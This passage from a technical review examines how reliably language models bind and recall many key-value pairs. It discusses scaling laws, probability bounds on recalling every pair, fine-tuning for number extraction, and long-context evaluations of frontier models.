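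The ratio of 26 doesn't measure what training adds, because the 3.7 comes from the share of training runs that learned the task at each load, while K50 describes how well one finished model recalls. The predicted K50 is also impossible. Normalised recall is 1 at one pair by definition, so K50 must be above 1. The law gives a K50 below one pair for models smaller than about 55 million parameters, and the smallest model in the fit is well above that size. The result does show that a very small transformer can learn to bind a few pairs.

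The training time grew steeply with the number of pairs. In two independent implementations, the median number of steps before a model learned the task was about

766 × n^2.58 and 667 × n^2.12

According to the two formulas, doubling the number of pairs takes four to six times as many steps. The first gives about 27,000 steps for four pairs and 164,000 for eight, and the second gives about 13,000 and 55,000. The exponent in the second formula depends heavily on the eight-pair results, which come from only two runs, and it falls to 1.7 without them.

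These medians leave out runs that did not learn the task within their training budget. If 40% of runs succeed, the median among them is the time by which 20% of all runs have learned the task, and the 60% that failed would need longer than the budget. The share of successful runs may change with load, so the true exponent could be higher or lower. The success rate also varied about nine times as much between random seeds as chance alone would produce.

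No one seems to have measured how much training it would take to raise the K50 of a pretrained model. The closest evidence is about fine-tuning. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn a written description of a planning problem into code for a solver. The model has to choose the right equations and put every number from the text in its proper place. The paper counts any error in the second step as a binding error, including a miscopied digit, which is broader than confusing two entities.

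Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B only to extract the numbers in a structured form, then had an untuned copy write the code from its output. The pair solved 58.1% of resource allocation problems, while a single copy fine-tuned on the whole task solved 51.2%. The untuned copy solved every problem when given the correct numbers, so the remaining errors came from the extraction.

The fine-tuned extractor scored 99.2% on problems like those in its training data but only 11.2% on others. Scores on unfamiliar problems were much higher where the data always had the same format, at 91.7% for transport and 100% for scheduling. Fine-tuning can therefore remove most binding errors from a familiar kind of text, but it may not do so for free-form descriptions.

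### From one question to several pairs

A model that writes solver code must get every number right, whereas most binding tests ask about one pair at a time. Let p_j be the probability of recalling pair j. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate failure probabilities, and the model can't recall all the pairs more often than it recalls the hardest one. Therefore

1 − sum of (1 − p_j) ≤ probability of recalling all pairs ≤ smallest p_j

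If the left side is negative, the lower bound is zero. For ten pairs with 95% recall each, the probability of recalling all ten ranges from 0.50, if the errors never occur together, to 0.95, if they always do. If the errors are independent, it is 0.95^10, or about 0.60.

| Pairs needed | Recall per pair | Lowest possible | Independent errors | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
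| 10 | 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% | 61% | 99% |

To guarantee 95% for all ten pairs however the errors are related, each pair needs a recall of 99.5%.

Tests that ask one randomly chosen question per list measure average recall over the pairs, which can hide a weak pair. If a model always recalls nine pairs and recalls the tenth half the time, its average is 95%, but it gets all ten right only 50% of the time. A pattern like this is plausible because recall depends on a pair's place in the list. Ravulapalli and Chadha asked one question about each list, so they couldn't measure how often errors occur together.

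A model is less likely to get a longer list entirely right, because it recalls each pair less reliably and there are more pairs to recall. For a model with a one-pair score of 0.99, a K50 of 40 and a slope of 1.8, the logistic formula gives a recall of 97% per pair on a list of five pairs and 92% on a list of ten. If errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole list right falls from 85% to 42%.

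Gao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on several lookups at once. The models had to return long identifiers stored under different keys, and the number of keys grew with the length of the text, from four at 8,000 tokens to eight at 16,000. Scores fell from above 90% at 8,000 tokens to zero at 16,000. The largest model's recall of a single identifier declined gradually, from 96% at 1,000 tokens to 63% at 32,000.

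The limit of 128 tokens on each answer is a likelier cause of the drop to exactly zero than the researchers' explanation, which is that individual failures add up. That limit is probably too short for eight identifiers of 36 characters. If a model gets all four keys right 90% of the time, independent errors at the same rate would still leave it right on all eight keys 81% of the time.

### Frontier models

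No one seems to have published a curve of recall against the number of pairs for any frontier model of 2026. The size law also can't be checked on most of these models, because their developers don't disclose parameter counts. Other tests provide only partial evidence.

Recent commercial models can easily look up a few items. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on a tool for removing repeated text from prompts, reports that GPT-5.1 scored 100% on a RULER test of retrieval with several keys at 8,000 tokens, as did Gemini at 8,000 and 16,000. Each score comes from 50 questions, so the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. Such tests also include too few items to show where recall begins to fail.

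*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two other commercial models on texts of 512,000 tokens. The models scored close to the maximum on recall tasks. But when they had to track a long series of changes, such as swaps of cups with balls under them, they often did no better than simple guessing strategies. The researchers told the models not to solve these tasks with code, though the models might use it in practice.

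This fits the evidence from streams of updates, where models often returned outdated values. But Yen and colleagues lengthened the texts by adding changes, so their results don't show how many separate pairs the models can hold.

Tasks that need hundreds of values at once are harder even without changes. In the planning problems, Gao and colleagues kept the type of problem the same and increased the data from an average of 1,400 tokens to 23,000. On transport problems, GPT-5's score fell from 100% to 90%, and the smaller GPT-5-Nano's fell from 100% to 32%. Across three types of problem, GPT-5's average score fell from 83% to 68%, and GPT-5-Nano's fell from 72% to 11%.

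Both models may still be very accurate on each value. If a problem had 600 values and the errors were independent, a score of 90% would mean 99.98% accuracy per value, and a score of 32% would mean 99.8%. So a small difference in per-value accuracy can make one model usable and another unusable.

In another experiment, the numbers were moved from the prompt to a file that the model's code could read. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved 100% of problems instead of 83%, and GPT-5-Nano 65% instead of 38%. Adding irrelevant text to restore the prompt's original length made no significant difference, so length was not the problem. However, with the file, a model no longer has to copy the numbers or assign them to entities, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

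Some of the errors are clearly binding errors. In one resource allocation problem with 12 variables and 13 constraints, GPT-5 reproduced everything correctly except that it also put a coefficient from the constraint on safety risk into the one on delivery times. The answer was wrong but looked reasonable, because the mistake only changed the best possible result from 581.41 to 580.06.

More capable models also did better on sentences that attach two bindings to one word. The strongest evidence against a benefit from size comes from algebra problems with parallel branches. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), seven models solved problems with up to 12 branches perfectly, but their accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30. Qwen3 235B failed at the same point as Llama 3 8B, although it has about 30 times as many parameters. *Beyond Accuracy* attributes this to the transformer design and concludes that scale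 doesn't help.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. A model has to calculate the result of each branch and then combine them, so it could fail at the arithmetic even if it kept the branches apart. The two models also come from different families, and the Pythia and Qwen2.5 results show how much the effect of size can differ between families. Testing several sizes of one recent family on lists of the same length but with different numbers of pairs would separate these effects.
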